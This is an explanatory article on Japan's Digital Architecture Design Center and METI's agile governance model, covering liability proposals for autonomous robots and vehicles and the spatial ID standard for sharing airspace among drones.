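# Japan's Digital Architecture Design Center and METI's agile governance

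## The center and the idea of agile governance

Japan's Digital Architecture Design Center (DADC) designs how digital systems run by different operators should fit together. It was established in May 2020 within IPA, a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Around the same time, METI developed a model of regulation called agile governance. Under this model, governments, companies and citizens keep revising their rules and technical systems, and they also revise the underlying goals when circumstances change.

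METI makes Japan's industrial policy, and IPA does much of the related technical work, including cybersecurity, data engineering and training. In *Digital ecosystem on the DPI*, a slide deck from inside the agency, Hiramoto (2025) described IPA as a technology policy think tank that also carries out policy. IPA (2025) reported having more than 600 specialists across all its centers.

Both DADC and agile governance take their purpose from Society 5.0, the Japanese government's vision of a human-centered society that closely joins digital and physical systems. It is called 5.0 because it follows four earlier stages of society, based on hunting and gathering, farming, industry, and information. In an information society, a hospital stores X-rays as data, but a doctor still reads them. In Society 5.0, software takes over some of the judging and acting through cyber-physical systems, such as delivery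 robots, in which software and data control or respond to things in the physical world.

Such a robot depends on maps, payment services and traffic data that other organizations run. Together they form a "system of systems", in which each part is a complete system with its own operator. In *Strategies of Digital Architecture Design Center to achieve Society 5.0*, DADC's head, Yutaka Saito (2020), listed the risks of such an arrangement as unexpected links between systems, failures that spread further, and unclear responsibility. He proposed to address them through architecture, a systems engineering term for the basic concept of a system as reflected in its parts, their relations and the principles for changing them. DADC uses the term to cover rules and regulations as well as hardware and software. An architecture for delivery robots would therefore specify both who supplies the map and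 who is responsible for a collision.

### Why METI wanted a design center

Saito (2021) wrote in *Future Society Created by Architecture* that each Japanese industry had built digital infrastructure for itself, and that each ministry regulated its own industries by reference to physical things rather than data. He feared that this would prevent Japanese companies from running fully data-driven businesses and that the data would accumulate abroad. Noriyuki Yanagawa, the University of Tokyo economist who chaired METI's study group on governance, made a similar point about law in his preface to METI's *Governance Innovation* (2020). He wrote that Japanese business laws assume separate industries, while data from connected devices is often useful in an industry quite unlike the one that collected it. Both men wanted to replace the vertical divisions with horizontal ones, so that a function such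 as identification or payment would have common infrastructure and rules across industries.

The motive was partly commercial. In IPA's *デジタルアーキテクチャ・デザインセンター* (2026), a brochure named after the center, Saito contrasted Japan with the United States, where platform companies such as Amazon and Google lead; China, where the state drives change; and Europe, where common rules come first. Japanese companies had digitized one by one without connecting to each other. He proposed a different route for Japan, with DADC as a neutral hub between industry, universities and government. He predicted that a shared blueprint would make Japanese firms more competitive, but gave no figures to support this.

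According to METI's *デジタルアーキテクチャ・デザインセンター*, a paper for a government council, the idea entered policy in June 2019, when the government's IT policy outline raised the possibility of a body that would design architectures on request. The cabinet approved an amendment to the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing that October, and IPA opened the center when the amended Act took effect in May 2020. The charter followed on October 16, 2020, and commits DADC to transparent and neutral discussion and to open participation. Some accounts put the founding in 2021, probably because Saito dated it May 15, 2021 in his July 2021 slide deck, although he also wrote there that the center had been founded a year earlier.

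Saito spent almost four decades at Hitachi, rising to executive vice president, and then moved to the robot maker Fanuc. He still held a senior post there when he took charge of DADC. By March 2026 he headed both the center and IPA as a whole.

### How a project runs

A project begins with a request from the government or companies. IPA's *About us*, an earlier description of the center, lists the areas from which the center picks its themes: regulation that has to accommodate new technology, public procurement that wastes money on duplicate systems, and industrial infrastructure that needs a public body to coordinate it. DADC then forms a working group with companies, regulators and academics, some of whom join the center as members for the project. The group works out a design, DADC proposes it, and government and business carry it out.

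DADC's work on smart buildings followed the whole sequence. In May 2021 DADC invited proposals from the private sector for its Incubation Lab. One of the subjects it chose was a "building OS", a platform that links a building's equipment to outside services. A feasibility study began that July. IPA reported that by 2026 DADC had designed an architecture, published guidelines and helped companies to found a consortium that promotes smart buildings. Not every subject gets that far. After the first Incubation Lab ended in March 2021, DADC began full design work on one subject but concluded that another needed practical uses first and that companies should lead.

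DADC is not a regulator, so when a design needs a change in the law, a new standard or more research, the center tries to persuade the responsible bodies to act. Saito's team knew early that the center's influence depended on consent. When they studied comparable efforts abroad, including Gaia-X, a European project for shared data infrastructure, they found that implementation took several years and that the organizers had worked on consensus as well as the quality of the design from the start.

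Three concerns run through the designs:

- **Links between layers.** A reliable stack has to connect physical devices at the bottom with data and services at the top.
- **Links between modules.** Services that different companies have developed separately should be able to work together.
- **Governance.** Someone has to decide how society may use these connections and who controls the risks.

DADC's first working groups each focused mainly on one of these. The group on autonomous mobile robots, which started with drones, worked on shared layers. A group on regional transport worked on links between services, and the Smart Safety group, which dealt with industrial plant maintenance, worked on governance.

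It is harder to establish how well the center performs. IPA's description of DADC's role includes a roadmap for monitoring and updating each architecture, which is close to what METI calls for in its theory. But the 2026 brochure presents the center's work as a list of outputs, such as guidelines issued and services launched. It contains no budget, headcount or results against targets for DADC.

### For, of and by innovation

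In 2019, METI convened its Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0. The group of lawyers, economists, engineers and executives published three reports between July 2020 and January 2022.

The 2020 report starts from a dilemma. A government that removes rules to encourage new technology loses control of new risks, but writing new rules for those risks slows the technology down. METI's study group thought the choice between more and less regulation was often the wrong one, because the underlying method had stopped working. Under that method, parliament writes detailed rules, officials check compliance periodically, and courts punish violations. This suits a society that changes slowly, where people collect the data and make the decisions, and where business stays within national borders.

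The group split its aim into governance *for*, *of* and *by* innovation, and METI's third report (2022) gives examples of each. Governance *for* innovation removes obstacles and builds confidence. For example, Japan's hotel law left the status of private home-sharing unclear until a new act made it explicitly legal in June 2018. Governance *of* innovation protects people and their rights. As a warning, the group cites Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, abandoned a planned smart district in May 2020 after residents objected to how it would collect and manage data about them. Governance *by* innovation uses new technology to supervise. Plants under Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act normally shut down once a year for inspection, but since 2017 those with connected sensors and advanced risk management have been able to run for up to eight years without stopping.

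The main legal proposal was to move from rule-based regulation, which prescribes conduct, to goal-based regulation, which states what the public wants protected and leaves the method to the company. The study group acknowledged that this change gives officials more discretion and leaves companies unsure what the law forbids, and that small firms without experts may do too much or too little. To address these problems, it proposed a middle tier of non-binding guidelines and standards, which companies, users, engineers and academics would write together. The group admitted that if everyone treats the guidelines as binding, they become detailed rules again.

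### Two loops

The second report, METI's *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2021), introduced the term "agile" to the theory. The word comes from software development, where teams build, test and revise in cycles of a week to a month. Governance cycles take longer and involve more people.

The model consists of two loops. In the inner loop, an organization designs a system, runs it, evaluates whether it meets its goals, and improves the design if it does not. The study group pointed out that this is the plan-do-check-act cycle of quality management. METI added the outer loop, in which the organization keeps analyzing outside conditions and risks and asks whether the goals still make sense. Sometimes the goals can stay the same even though conditions have changed. Throughout, those in charge owe an explanation to everyone the system affects. "System" covers organizations and rules as well as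 technology, so the model applies to laws as well as software.

The 2020 report used self-driving cars as an example. Traditional traffic law sets fixed rules for drivers, such as the ban on using a hand-held phone or watching a screen. Such a ban is much less necessary at SAE Level 3, where the car drives itself under set conditions but may hand control back to the driver. Japan's 2019 amendments lift the ban if the vehicle is in proper repair, the conditions for automated driving hold and the driver is ready to take over. The 2018 safety guidelines set a goal for the car itself. It must cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable accidents under the conditions for which the maker designed the system. Ten requirements, including data recorders and cybersecurity, support this goal without prescribing a particular technology.

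Suppose the recorders show cars braking late for cyclists at dusk. In the inner loop, the maker corrects the software, obtains the transport minister's permission to send the update where the law requires it, and checks the new data. If delivery robots then start sharing the road, the old list of foreseeable accidents is out of date, and the maker and regulator have to go back to the goal. The example also shows a gap, because "reasonably" is not a measurement. Before anyone can evaluate the cars, someone has to choose an indicator, such as collisions per million kilometers, and a level that the public will accept. Under the theory, everyone affected makes that choice through discussion, and the result depends heavily on who takes part.

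The two reports differ somewhat on goals. In 2020 the study group argued for goal-based law because the law's ultimate objectives, such as safety and privacy, would not change significantly while technology did. A year later it wrote that goals change constantly. A hierarchy of goals partly reconciles the two positions. Happiness and liberty stay fixed at the top, values such as privacy shift in meaning, and concrete targets change most. METI's slides of April 2021, *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION ver.2*, illustrate the middle level with privacy, which was once a right not to have others peer into one's private life and now also includes a claim to proper handling of one's data online. Still, the revised theory requires more of a regulator than the original did, because stable goals guide companies while the rules change, and the outer loop makes those goals less stable.

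### Who does what

Under this model, the government is no longer the only rule-maker. It brings the parties together and designs incentives. Companies write much of the detail and monitor themselves, because they hold the information. They must "comply and explain", which means showing how they meet a goal and how they control the risks. Corporate governance codes usually require companies only to comply *or* explain. Citizens become evaluators rather than passive beneficiaries, through the market, public comment and participation in design.

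An obvious worry is that companies will be too lenient in assessing themselves. The study group proposed checks proportionate to the risk, ranging from self-assessment to external audit, and penalties that reflect the harm done. It was less sure about the role of citizens. The 2021 report acknowledges that most users can judge a service's interface but not its algorithms or what happens to their data. Its proposed remedy, simulations that let people see a system from the operator's side, remained only a suggestion.

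Someone also has to decide which tool to use for each job, a task METI's study group called "governance of governance". In the arrangement it sketched, law sets the goal, companies choose the means, buyers and communities judge the results, and the government or a neutral body brings the parties together to build infrastructure that nobody would build alone. The mix depends on the risk, so a nuclear power plant may need detailed legal rules while a low-risk product may need no regulation. The overall plan is also reviewed and revised through the same loops, and the group thought this work required specialized public agencies open to outside experts and stakeholders.

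The bill behind DADC dates from 2019, before the first report appeared. When IPA set up a task force that December to prepare the center, METI's group described its job as designing common technical standards for using data across sectors. The center and METI's work on agile governance then developed together, and the 2020 report already cites the planned center in its passage on designing an architecture for governance. A column in the 2021 report gives the center a more ambitious purpose, stating that Japan established it to put governance of governance into practice, which simplifies this history a little.

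DADC and the study group also shared people. Saito joined the study group for the 2021 report, which lists him with his DADC title. Seiko Shirasaka, the Keio University systems engineer who chaired DADC's advisory board, belonged to the study group from the first report on, as did two more of the board's nine members, the legal scholar Tatsuhiko Inatani and the AI entrepreneur Katsuya Uenoyama. The overlap makes it likely that the theory shaped the center's thinking, but it does not show that any given design went through both loops. Citizens had little representation on the council that METI launched in October 2020 to help select fields for DADC. Its thirteen members were mostly company leaders and academics, with one prefectural governor and nobody from a consumer organization or a trade union.

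### The center since 2025

The institutions around DADC have changed considerably since then. The Digital Agency, which runs the Japanese government's own digital reforms, had worked with the center project by project. In April 2025 it joined METI as a supervisor of IPA. In the presentation *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*, IPA executive Matano (2026) counted this among several additions to IPA's duties, which now include financial support for semiconductor and AI companies. IPA explained in *Shaping Evolution* that "promotion" of information technology no longer described its work, so its English name would become the Innovation Platform Agency. The change took effect on June 5, 2026, according to Washinmura's *Japan's IPA Unveils New Brand Identity with 'Beyond Digital' Tagline* (2026).

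Japan's AI Safety Institute is a separate unit that DADC does not run, although IPA has housed the institute's secretariat since February 2024. The institute links ten ministries and five government-related organizations.

The largest change for the center came in the second half of 2026, when IPA merged it with the Digital Infrastructure Center, which had opened in July 2023, and the Digital Transformation Department. The deputy head, Hideki Hanami (2026), still used the old name in July in *日本のデジタル・エコシステム 現在地とこれから*. The merged unit's English page, IPA's *Digital and AI systems Design Center* (2026), is dated October 27, and the unit keeps the abbreviation DADC. Before the merger, according to IPA's *Enabling digital transformations in industries and a society*, DADC concentrated on designs and advanced projects while the Digital Infrastructure Center built longer-term foundations. The new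 unit does both, and its stated mission is to turn designs into "sustainable real-world implementation". The merger brings it closer to the operation of systems, where the evidence for any later revision has to come from, but gives it no power to regulate them.

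## Safety and liability when autonomous systems are connected

When an accident involves several systems working together, investigators may not find the broken part or human mistake they usually look for. In slides from January 2024, Tatsuhiko Inatani, the legal scholar on DADC's advisory board, gave the example of a NASA Mars probe. Its builders had made every component correctly, but the components interacted unexpectedly in an unfamiliar environment, and the probe crashed.

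Delivery robots and smart buildings are harder still, because different companies run them. Takahashi (2021) explained for DADC in *Society5.0における安全確保を実現するガバナンスアーキテクチャのビジョン* that each company makes its own decisions and replaces its equipment on its own schedule. The companies therefore struggle to agree on a safety goal before a service starts and to foresee accidents once it is running. Machine learning makes accidents even harder to foresee, because the developers of a robot's vision software know that it will misread some scenes but cannot say in advance which ones.

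### The Smart Safety design

DADC's Smart Safety project studied how to govern such systems, and IPA published the first results in July 2021 in *スマート安全PJ中間成果*. The team analyzed the law on high-pressure gas plants, compared it with practice in fields such as self-driving cars and medical devices, and interviewed about 30 academics and company managers. It concluded that Japanese regulators demanded a uniform level of safety and added another rule after each accident. The team attributed this to a belief that safety means the absence of all danger. It proposed defining safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, which means admitting that some risk remains.

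The design is a cycle:

1. The regulator sets a safety goal. Takahashi suggested the principle known as ALARP, under which an operator reduces risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable.
2. The regulator and private bodies decide where to keep fixed rules and where to state only a goal. At a plant, for example, risk management based on continuous sensor data might replace visual inspections at set intervals.
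3. The operator runs the system and discloses the risks it finds and what it did about them. Others evaluate the results.
4. Those involved analyze how risks inside and outside the system have changed, for example because a new partner has connected to it.
5. If the goal no longer fits, they revise it.

These steps restate METI's two loops in safety engineering terms. The team wanted both loops to run whenever conditions changed, instead of only on inspection dates.

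The operator has the main responsibility for managing risk. Third-party bodies, such as auditors, certifiers and trade associations, write technical standards and check whether operators meet the goals. The regulator writes the goals into law and supervises the third parties, including by checking whether the risk information they rely on is genuine. Citizens' groups read the disclosures, take part in a continuing dialogue and can propose rules.

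The third-party body matters most when systems are connected. The IPA team noted that a system can endanger another company's system even when it is working normally, so an operator that studies only its own equipment will miss this hazard. Someone has to assess how effects spread between systems, how reliable the AI components are, and whether a cyberattack could cause physical harm.

The project also outlined who should be responsible for a machine's wrong decision. A human could keep making the decisions, make the final decision with advice from AI, or leave the decision to AI while the company accepts product liability. For wider use, the team also suggested certifying companies, combining compensation for victims with an exemption for unforeseeable risks, and reducing sanctions for companies that help find the cause. METI's study group developed much the same package four years later.

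IPA kept the design abstract so that it would fit several industries, and called it a hypothesis to test in particular fields from fiscal 2021 onward, starting with autonomous mobile robots. It also found that Japan had too few organizations able to certify and to write standards, a serious gap because the design relies on them heavily.

### An illustration: the robot in the lobby

In a hypothetical accident, a delivery robot in an office building relies on a ceiling sensor, run by the building's manager, to detect whether the corridor around the corner is empty. The sensor reports every two seconds, as its specification allows. The robot's maker then releases a software update, trained in buildings with faster sensors, that lets the robot take a corner without slowing down if the corridor is clear. A woman steps into the corridor between two reports, and the robot hits her, even though it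 had passed all its tests.

Under the Smart Safety design, the robot's operator would restore the lower speed that day, without waiting for an inspector, and disclose what had happened. A third-party body would compare the robot's log with the building's, find the delay, and ask whether other buildings have slow sensors. It might then amend the technical standard so that a robot has to check how old its information is. The tenants' association could read the findings and argue for keeping robots out of the lobby at rush hour. The regulator might conclude that its goal was too narrow because it covered the safety of the robot but not of the robot and building together.

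All of this depends on two companies handing over their logs, even though one of them may have to pay for the woman's injuries. The Smart Safety team assumed that the companies would share information. Whether they will is a legal question, separate from the technical question of whether the data can be combined.

### The Ritsumeikan test

Ritsumeikan University worked on the technical question for NEDO, a public research funder. According to the trade site DRONE.jp, the university began in September 2023 with delivery robots for a coffee shop on its Osaka Ibaraki campus. The full-scale trial started on May 19, 2024, a date JST's *Aiming to establish digital infrastructure and rules for safe operation* (2024) also reported. The university added delivery robots for the campus co-op shop, along with cleaning and security robots.

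Researchers built a data system, the Agile Governance Platform, that combines sensor readings from the moving robots with readings from cameras and LiDAR units (laser distance sensors) in the buildings. They wanted to identify the cause of an accident or near miss quickly and pass the information on before something similar happened elsewhere. Ritsumeikan's project outline also includes a prototype that connects the simulators of several robots and control systems, so engineers can study combinations of them with less manual work.

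The project's design is better documented than its results. DRONE.jp gives no count of robots, accidents or near misses, and doesn't compare how long investigators needed with and without the shared data. One product of the project is Ritsumeikan's *SYSTEM OF SYSTEMS 運用ガイドライン* (2025), a guideline for joint research on the campus test bed. A campus is also a more favorable place for such a trial than a city center with competing companies, because a single institution controls the campus and can make data sharing a condition of entry.

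The university itself saw that technology would not be enough. In its April 2025 presentation to NEDO, it complained that Japanese trials in special zones do not lead to real services, and linked this to the law's emphasis on whether someone failed in a duty to avoid an accident.

### METI's 2025 proposal

METI's study group argued in *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (September 2025) that regulation, criminal sanctions and civil liability all rest on the assumption that someone can say beforehand what the right conduct is.

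The group's main example is a driver-assistance system, which relies on the driver to step in when it fails. In 2020, a Yokohama court convicted a driver who became drowsy while using such a system and caused a fatal crash. But research in cognitive science suggests that people are less attentive when a machine helps them, and that even trained baggage inspectors miss dangerous items if these are rare enough. Punishing the driver does not fix the design, and detailed rules for the manufacturer are risky because nobody yet knows which interface is best and a promising solution may later prove harmful. A manufacturer that had to pay for all the damage might not build the system at all.

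The group therefore wanted the legal test to be whether a company had looked for risks, told others about them and corrected its faults. It proposed changing three areas of law together.

**Civil liability.** Inatani explained in an opinion paper for a Digital Agency group that a car's operator currently pays for injuries, and the manufacturer of a self-driving system pays only if the operator or insurer can prove a defect. The group proposed strict liability, under which those who develop or supply a system compensate victims even if the developer or supplier was not at fault. A robot maker would then keep adding safety features as long as each one cost less than the compensation it saved, and no court would have to decide which features were necessary. Strict liability would also make a company with more robots pay for the additional injuries they cause, whereas under negligence law a careful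 company pays nothing whether it runs ten robots or ten thousand.

The group proposed one exemption from liability, for risks nobody has recognized, as distinct from risks that companies know how to control and risks they know about but cannot yet control. A company cannot put a price on an unrecognized risk, so it would not be liable if it could prove that it had searched properly for risks, for instance by following a certifier's standard. The group argued that this differs from negligence because a negligence court judges the search for risks, the prediction of harm and the precautions, whereas under its proposal outsiders would judge only the search. Once a company had identified a risk, it would choose its own precautions and always pay if they failed.

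Under the proposal, the robot's maker would pay for the lobby accident if its engineers had known about slow sensors, even if their precautions were reasonable, but not if they had searched well and missed the problem. The proposal is less helpful for deciding how to split the cost between the maker and the building manager. The group expected shared liability to give both a reason to talk to each other, but it left the split for further study, which is a large omission for systems of systems.

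The model for sanctions is the deferred prosecution agreement, which American prosecutors use widely and Britain adopted in 2013. The prosecutor postpones the case, and in return the company admits the facts, cooperates with investigators, compensates victims, reforms itself and pays a penalty. If the company breaks the agreement, the prosecutor goes ahead with the case and already has the company's admission. A company is blamed mainly for hiding or ignoring a problem, and less for the accident itself.

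Authorities would move to goal-based rules and, where possible, certify the company and its procedures rather than each product model, because approving each model can delay urgent software updates. Real-time monitoring and a duty to report serious incidents immediately could replace some checks before sale.

Each change is meant to offset a weakness in another. Strict liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent accidents, and the exemption keeps it from abandoning a useful product for fear of unknown risks. The exemption also gives the company an incentive to lie about what it knew, so the sanctions have to make lying worse for the company than admitting the truth. Regulators and certifiers can then learn from these admissions which standards are out of date.

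### Objections and replies

The group offered all this as options and acknowledged strong support for keeping the present law. Inatani and Hiroki Habuka, both of Kyoto University, were among its 38 members. The report does not attribute arguments to individuals, so it does not show what Habuka contributed to the replies, but its passages on prosecution repeatedly cite Inatani's research.

Moral hazard is the objection the group took most seriously. A company could appear to search properly for risks, conceal what it found and claim the exemption. The group replied that false reporting should carry penalties, in the worst cases heavy enough to force a company out of the business. Inatani also proposes rewarding whistleblowers and having a committee of experts decide on exemptions. He expects the agreements to bring in enough information to expose abuse.

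This would work only if companies were afraid of prosecution, and in Japan they have less reason to be. In the United States, by Inatani's account, agreements with listed companies cost them over $100 million on average, and whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 percent of a penalty. Japan raised its maximum corporate fine for bribing foreign officials in 2023, from 300 million yen to 1 billion yen (roughly $7 million). METI's group warned that copying the bargain without the surrounding institutions would fail. It recorded one suggestion to create severe criminal liability for every party connected with an accident, so that there would be a prosecution to defer. Because such liability conflicts with the principle that punishment requires guilt, Inatani proposes a milder version, a separate system of sanctions under an agency other than the prosecutors' office.

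In reply to concerns about legal uncertainty, Inatani argues that the present law is already unpredictable. Developers are always negligent if a court stresses that they knew their AI would sometimes fail, but never if it stresses that they could not foresee the particular failure. He proposed using a doctrine called "permitted risk" to protect individual developers from prosecution when their system met its performance standard. The study group added that a company practicing agile governance sincerely would not suffer unexpected penalties. But whether a company acted "sincerely" is no easier to measure than whether it acted "reasonably". In practice, certifiers would have to define a proper search, and DADC had found in 2021 that Japan was short of certifiers.

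This model also raises concerns about democratic control, since private bodies and companies write many of the rules that parliament used to write. The group answered that the rule of law should extend to standards, algorithms and code, and that the people they affect should help write them. It conceded that a company often has to start with a provisional list of those people. Anyone wrongly left out should be able to go to court and demand a place in later decisions.

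That remedy comes late for someone a robot has already injured, and the group admitted that the cost of litigation keeps people from going to court. Its listed members included academics, lawyers and executives, but nobody from a consumer or victims' organization. The Digital Agency's group on self-driving vehicles did somewhat better. According to the agency's minutes for April 2024, an association of bereaved families of traffic-crime victims addressed a meeting that DADC staff also attended.

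The replies are most concrete on compensation. Each exemption means that a company does not have to pay a victim. Inatani would make the company pay at once and let it recover the money from a public fund if it later proved that the risk was undiscoverable. Compulsory insurance would cover companies that could not afford to pay. He argued that the public should contribute because the state is introducing these technologies as national policy and the whole population benefits. The study group agreed that compensation must be certain but did not decide where the money should come from. It mentioned private insurance with state reinsurance, as Japan has for earthquakes, and direct payments by the government.

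### What has become law or guidance

Parliament has changed the law on permission to drive more than the law on liability. After the 2019 amendments for Level 3 cars, it amended the Road Traffic Act in 2022 to provide for Level 4, where, under set conditions, no human driver has to stand by, according to Digital Agency slides from November 2025. The Act kept some fixed rules. Inatani objected to one that requires the operator of a self-driving service to send someone to the scene of an accident immediately, which makes it hard to run vehicles over a wide area.

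In December 2023 the Digital Agency, METI and the transport ministry started a joint group on rules for self-driving vehicles, led by the law professor Soichiro Kozuka, according to the Digital Agency's founding note. Inatani's ideas soon reached its agenda. A table from February 2024 (Digital Agency, 2024) lists, among the longer-term tasks, an exemption that depends only on whether a company searched properly for risks, together with relief for victims.

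The group also considered other solutions. The Digital Agency's *第5回事務局資料* (2024) records three:

| Option | Who pays | Expected effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the burden to manufacturers | The manufacturer, unless it disproves a defect | Strongest incentive for manufacturers |
| Exempt those who meet the standards | A fund financed by manufacturers | Depends on how good the regulations are |
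| Keep the present law | The vehicle's operator, who can claim against the manufacturer | Depends on whether such claims succeed |

The second option resembles METI's exemption, but manufacturers would finance the fund, so the industry would still pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented.

The conclusions were more cautious than Inatani's plan or METI's later report. In the August 2024 summary *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方について*, the Digital Agency called for specific, quantified safety standards and wanted authorities and courts to give appropriate weight to compliance with them when judging liability. This would reduce the uncertainty over what counts as a "reasonably foreseeable" accident, but it would also bring back some of the detail that goal-based regulation was supposed to remove. The agency also proposed updating the standards with evidence from accidents, which is the part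 of the plan closest to agile governance.

That evidence requires an investigator, but the existing committee, at a private traffic-accident research institute, has no legal powers and relies on voluntary cooperation. The Digital Agency wanted an independent body with powers like those of the Japan Transport Safety Board. Inatani went further and asked for one agency to oversee the safety of all AI systems, with staff moving between it and industry. This would bring in expertise but could also make the agency too close to the companies it supervises. A transport ministry working group followed in May 2025 with an interim summary that covered, among other subjects, how to manage driverless services and regulate taxi-booking platforms. The Transport Safety Board's annual report (2026) still described its work as covering three modes of transport, and its examples from 2025 concerned aircraft,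 trains and boats. This suggests that self-driving cars were not yet part of the Board's routine work that year.

Agile governance has advanced further in guidance than in statute. The G7's digital ministers endorsed an agile approach to emerging technologies at a meeting in Japan in April 2023. In April 2024, the Japanese government issued its AI guidelines for business, in which it asks companies that develop, provide or use AI to manage it through the agile cycle. The guidelines are voluntary and don't include the liability and sanctions that METI's study group considered necessary to make companies follow the cycle.

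## Shared infrastructure for drones, robots and self-driving vehicles

DADC's program on autonomous mobile robots covers drones, delivery robots and self-driving cars. Its first product was a study of how much of each drone flight people still had to manage by hand. IPA published the results in July 2021. The team interviewed 51 companies and other organizations, including regulators, and collected 428 opinions.

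### What drone operators did by hand

Before a flight, someone looked at a map, chose coordinates for each point on the route, sent much the same application to several authorities and loaded the route into the drone. A pilot handled takeoff and landing. The drone could hit an unknown obstacle during the flight, and a person had to be ready to take over. Warnings of approaching crewed aircraft came by email.

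Japan was already building systems to identify drones and manage their traffic, but the data stayed within each organization and vehicle type. Ministries asked operators for plans and flight details. Manufacturers did not supply a drone's position, heading and speed unless the law required it, although software could have extracted them. Operators had to send different data to different bodies and keep their own flight logs. The team considered an app that would file everything for them, but it would have needed an update for every rule change and a way to reach every landowner under the route.

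In the proposed flow, the operator specifies only where the drone takes off and lands. Software plans the route using shared data on terrain, weather, radio reception and other flights, and sends the flight application to every authority that needs it. It also adjusts the route around other vehicles and new obstacles, while a person supervises remotely. This saves a lot of labor, but it makes each flight depend on data that other organizations must keep accurate.

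### The architecture of July 2022

The Digital Agency asked DADC to turn this into a design for all three kinds of vehicle and received it in July 2022. IPA's summary divides the system into layers, with governance running alongside all of them:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Use cases | Deliveries, passenger transport, inspection, security, entertainment |
| Platforms | Service sales, traffic management, 3D spatial information |
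| Data exchange | Identifiers, data models, authentication, shared software libraries |
| Computing and communications | Cloud services, data centers, networks |
| Physical infrastructure | Landing sites, charging stations, weather sensors, cameras |
| Vehicles | Drones, delivery robots, self-driving cars |

A customer orders through an intermediary, and a service company turns the order into a mission. A traffic manager assigns the route, monitors the vehicle and resolves conflicts, using maps and other data from a spatial information provider. Different companies can fill each of these roles. A separate safety system collects reports of near misses. DADC built METI's two loops into this part of the design. The number of accidents would show whether the goal had been met, near misses would give earlier evidence, and the architecture would be open to revision.

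The economic case rested on DADC's projection that selected drone services in Japan would be worth 1 trillion yen a year (roughly $7 billion) in the 2030s and 3 trillion in the 2040s. DADC also estimated that last-mile drone delivery alone would eventually need about 1 trillion yen of investment a year, so the vehicles would have to be heavily used to pay for themselves.

IPA's slides from February 2023 estimate the benefits of sharing service robots in a hypothetical building complex. For each yen spent, robots that serve food in restaurants would return 1.61 yen in benefits, room service robots 0.75 and lunchbox delivery robots 0.51. Run separately, these three services and a mobile snack shop would need 90 robots. Because their busy hours differ, a shared fleet of 75 could do all four jobs and return 1.70 yen for each yen spent. The calculation assumes that robots from different makers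 can work with the same building and the same control system, which the architecture was supposed to make possible.

An expert panel reviewed the drafts. According to the minutes of its second meeting, IPA's *第2回 自律移動ロボット将来ビジョン検討会議事録* (2022), the officials had concluded from the start that a good design would not spread by itself. They wanted "incentives and enforcement", meaning reasons to take part and government pressure to supply data and keep it current. Public uses such as disaster relief would come first, because the government can require them. Under the final design, users would also publish long-term plans and carry them out, and buyers would procure systems that fit the architecture.

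Some panelists doubted the pace. Shinji Suzuki, an aerospace engineer at the University of Tokyo, called drones and self-driving vehicles immature technologies. The law would allow drone flights over people from December 2022, but he warned against expecting a drone to deliver pizza to an apartment balcony that month. He wanted small pilot areas with loose rules, and a system that grew as people used it. Keisuke Haniuda, a consultant, returned to the shortage of certifiers and suggested developing one that specialized in autonomous robots.

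### Spatial IDs

To share airspace, vehicle operators need a common way to identify each part of it. A weather service, a building register and a drone company may describe the same place with different coordinates. A spatial ID is a standard code for a box-shaped piece of space, called a voxel, and all three can attach their data to it.

IPA's *Definitions of Spatial ID, Spatial Voxel, and Extended Specifications* (2026), the beta text of version 1.2, gives the code four parts, written z/f/x/y. The zoom level z sets the size of the box. Each step up in zoom cuts a box in half in all three directions and so makes eight smaller ones. The other three numbers give the position of the box, with h for elevation in meters and φ for latitude:

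- **Vertical index:** f = floor(2ᶻ × h ÷ 2²⁵)
- **East-west index:** x = floor(2ᶻ × (longitude + 180) ÷ 360)
- **North-south index:** y = floor(2ᶻ × ½ × (1 − ln(tan φ + 1 ÷ cos φ) ÷ π))

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The horizontal indices are the same as those of the square tiles in many web maps, so existing map data fits the grid without conversion. At zoom level z, a box is 2²⁵ ÷ 2ᶻ meters high, which is 1 meter at level 25 and 32 meters at level 20.

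For example, a point near the Tenryu River in Hamamatsu is at 34.81° north and 137.8° east, 100 meters above sea level. Boxes at zoom level 20 are 32 meters tall, and 100 ÷ 32 is 3.125, so the vertical index is 3 and the box extends from 96 to 128 meters. The horizontal formulas give 925659 and 416013. The full code is 20/3/925659/416013, and the box is about 31 meters wide at this latitude. Halving the last three numbers and rounding down gives the code of the larger box that contains it, 19/1/462829/208006.

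Height is measured from sea level. A drone flying 100 meters above ground that is 30 meters above sea level is at 130 meters, so its vertical index is 4. An operator who enters height above ground will reserve the wrong box.

### Detecting a conflict between two routes

Suppose operator A plans to inspect a bridge between 12:00 and 13:00 and registers every box its drone will pass through, including 20/3/925659/416013. Operator B wants to deliver medicine along the river and would cross the same box at 12:20, at an elevation of 110 meters. A computer compares the two lists and finds a code that appears in both with overlapping times, so it does not need to calculate the distance between two curved paths. B can wait until 13:00 or climb to 140 meters, where the vertical index is 4.

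DADC's 2023 slides describe a similar procedure. The user searches for boxes that contain buildings, restricted airspace or other flight plans, designs a route around them, and locks the boxes along that route for a set time. For the same project, the map company Zenrin built software that assesses the risk of a flight plan and attaches the results to spatial IDs so that other map systems can read them.

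The comparison is fast because it is coarse. It produces a warning for two drones at opposite ends of a 32-meter box, which may be safely apart, but misses two drones at 127 and 129 meters because they are in different boxes, although they are only 2 meters apart. A safe system therefore also has to check neighboring boxes, or add a margin for wind and positioning errors. If the operators use different zoom levels, it has to convert the codes too.

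A code also cannot determine who has to give way or confirm that B's drone is where B's plan puts it. The comparison will miss any company that registers nothing. Solving these problems requires tracking, priority rules and a duty to share flight plans, which belong to the traffic management and governance parts of the architecture.

### Standardization and slow adoption

IPA (2026) released the final version 1.2 on June 4, 2026. It adds codes for the polar regions. Few drone companies need these codes, but an international standard does. DADC is working through the Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), whose global grid standards must cover the entire Earth.

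According to METI/IPA's *第12回 4次元時空間情報基盤アーキテクチャ検討会 事務局資料* (2026), slides for the expert group on spatial IDs, two of the relevant OGC documents were early drafts in March 2026. A third was more advanced, and DADC was arranging to have spatial IDs described in an annex as one implementation. The target was an OGC standard in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, and an ISO standard by fiscal 2030.

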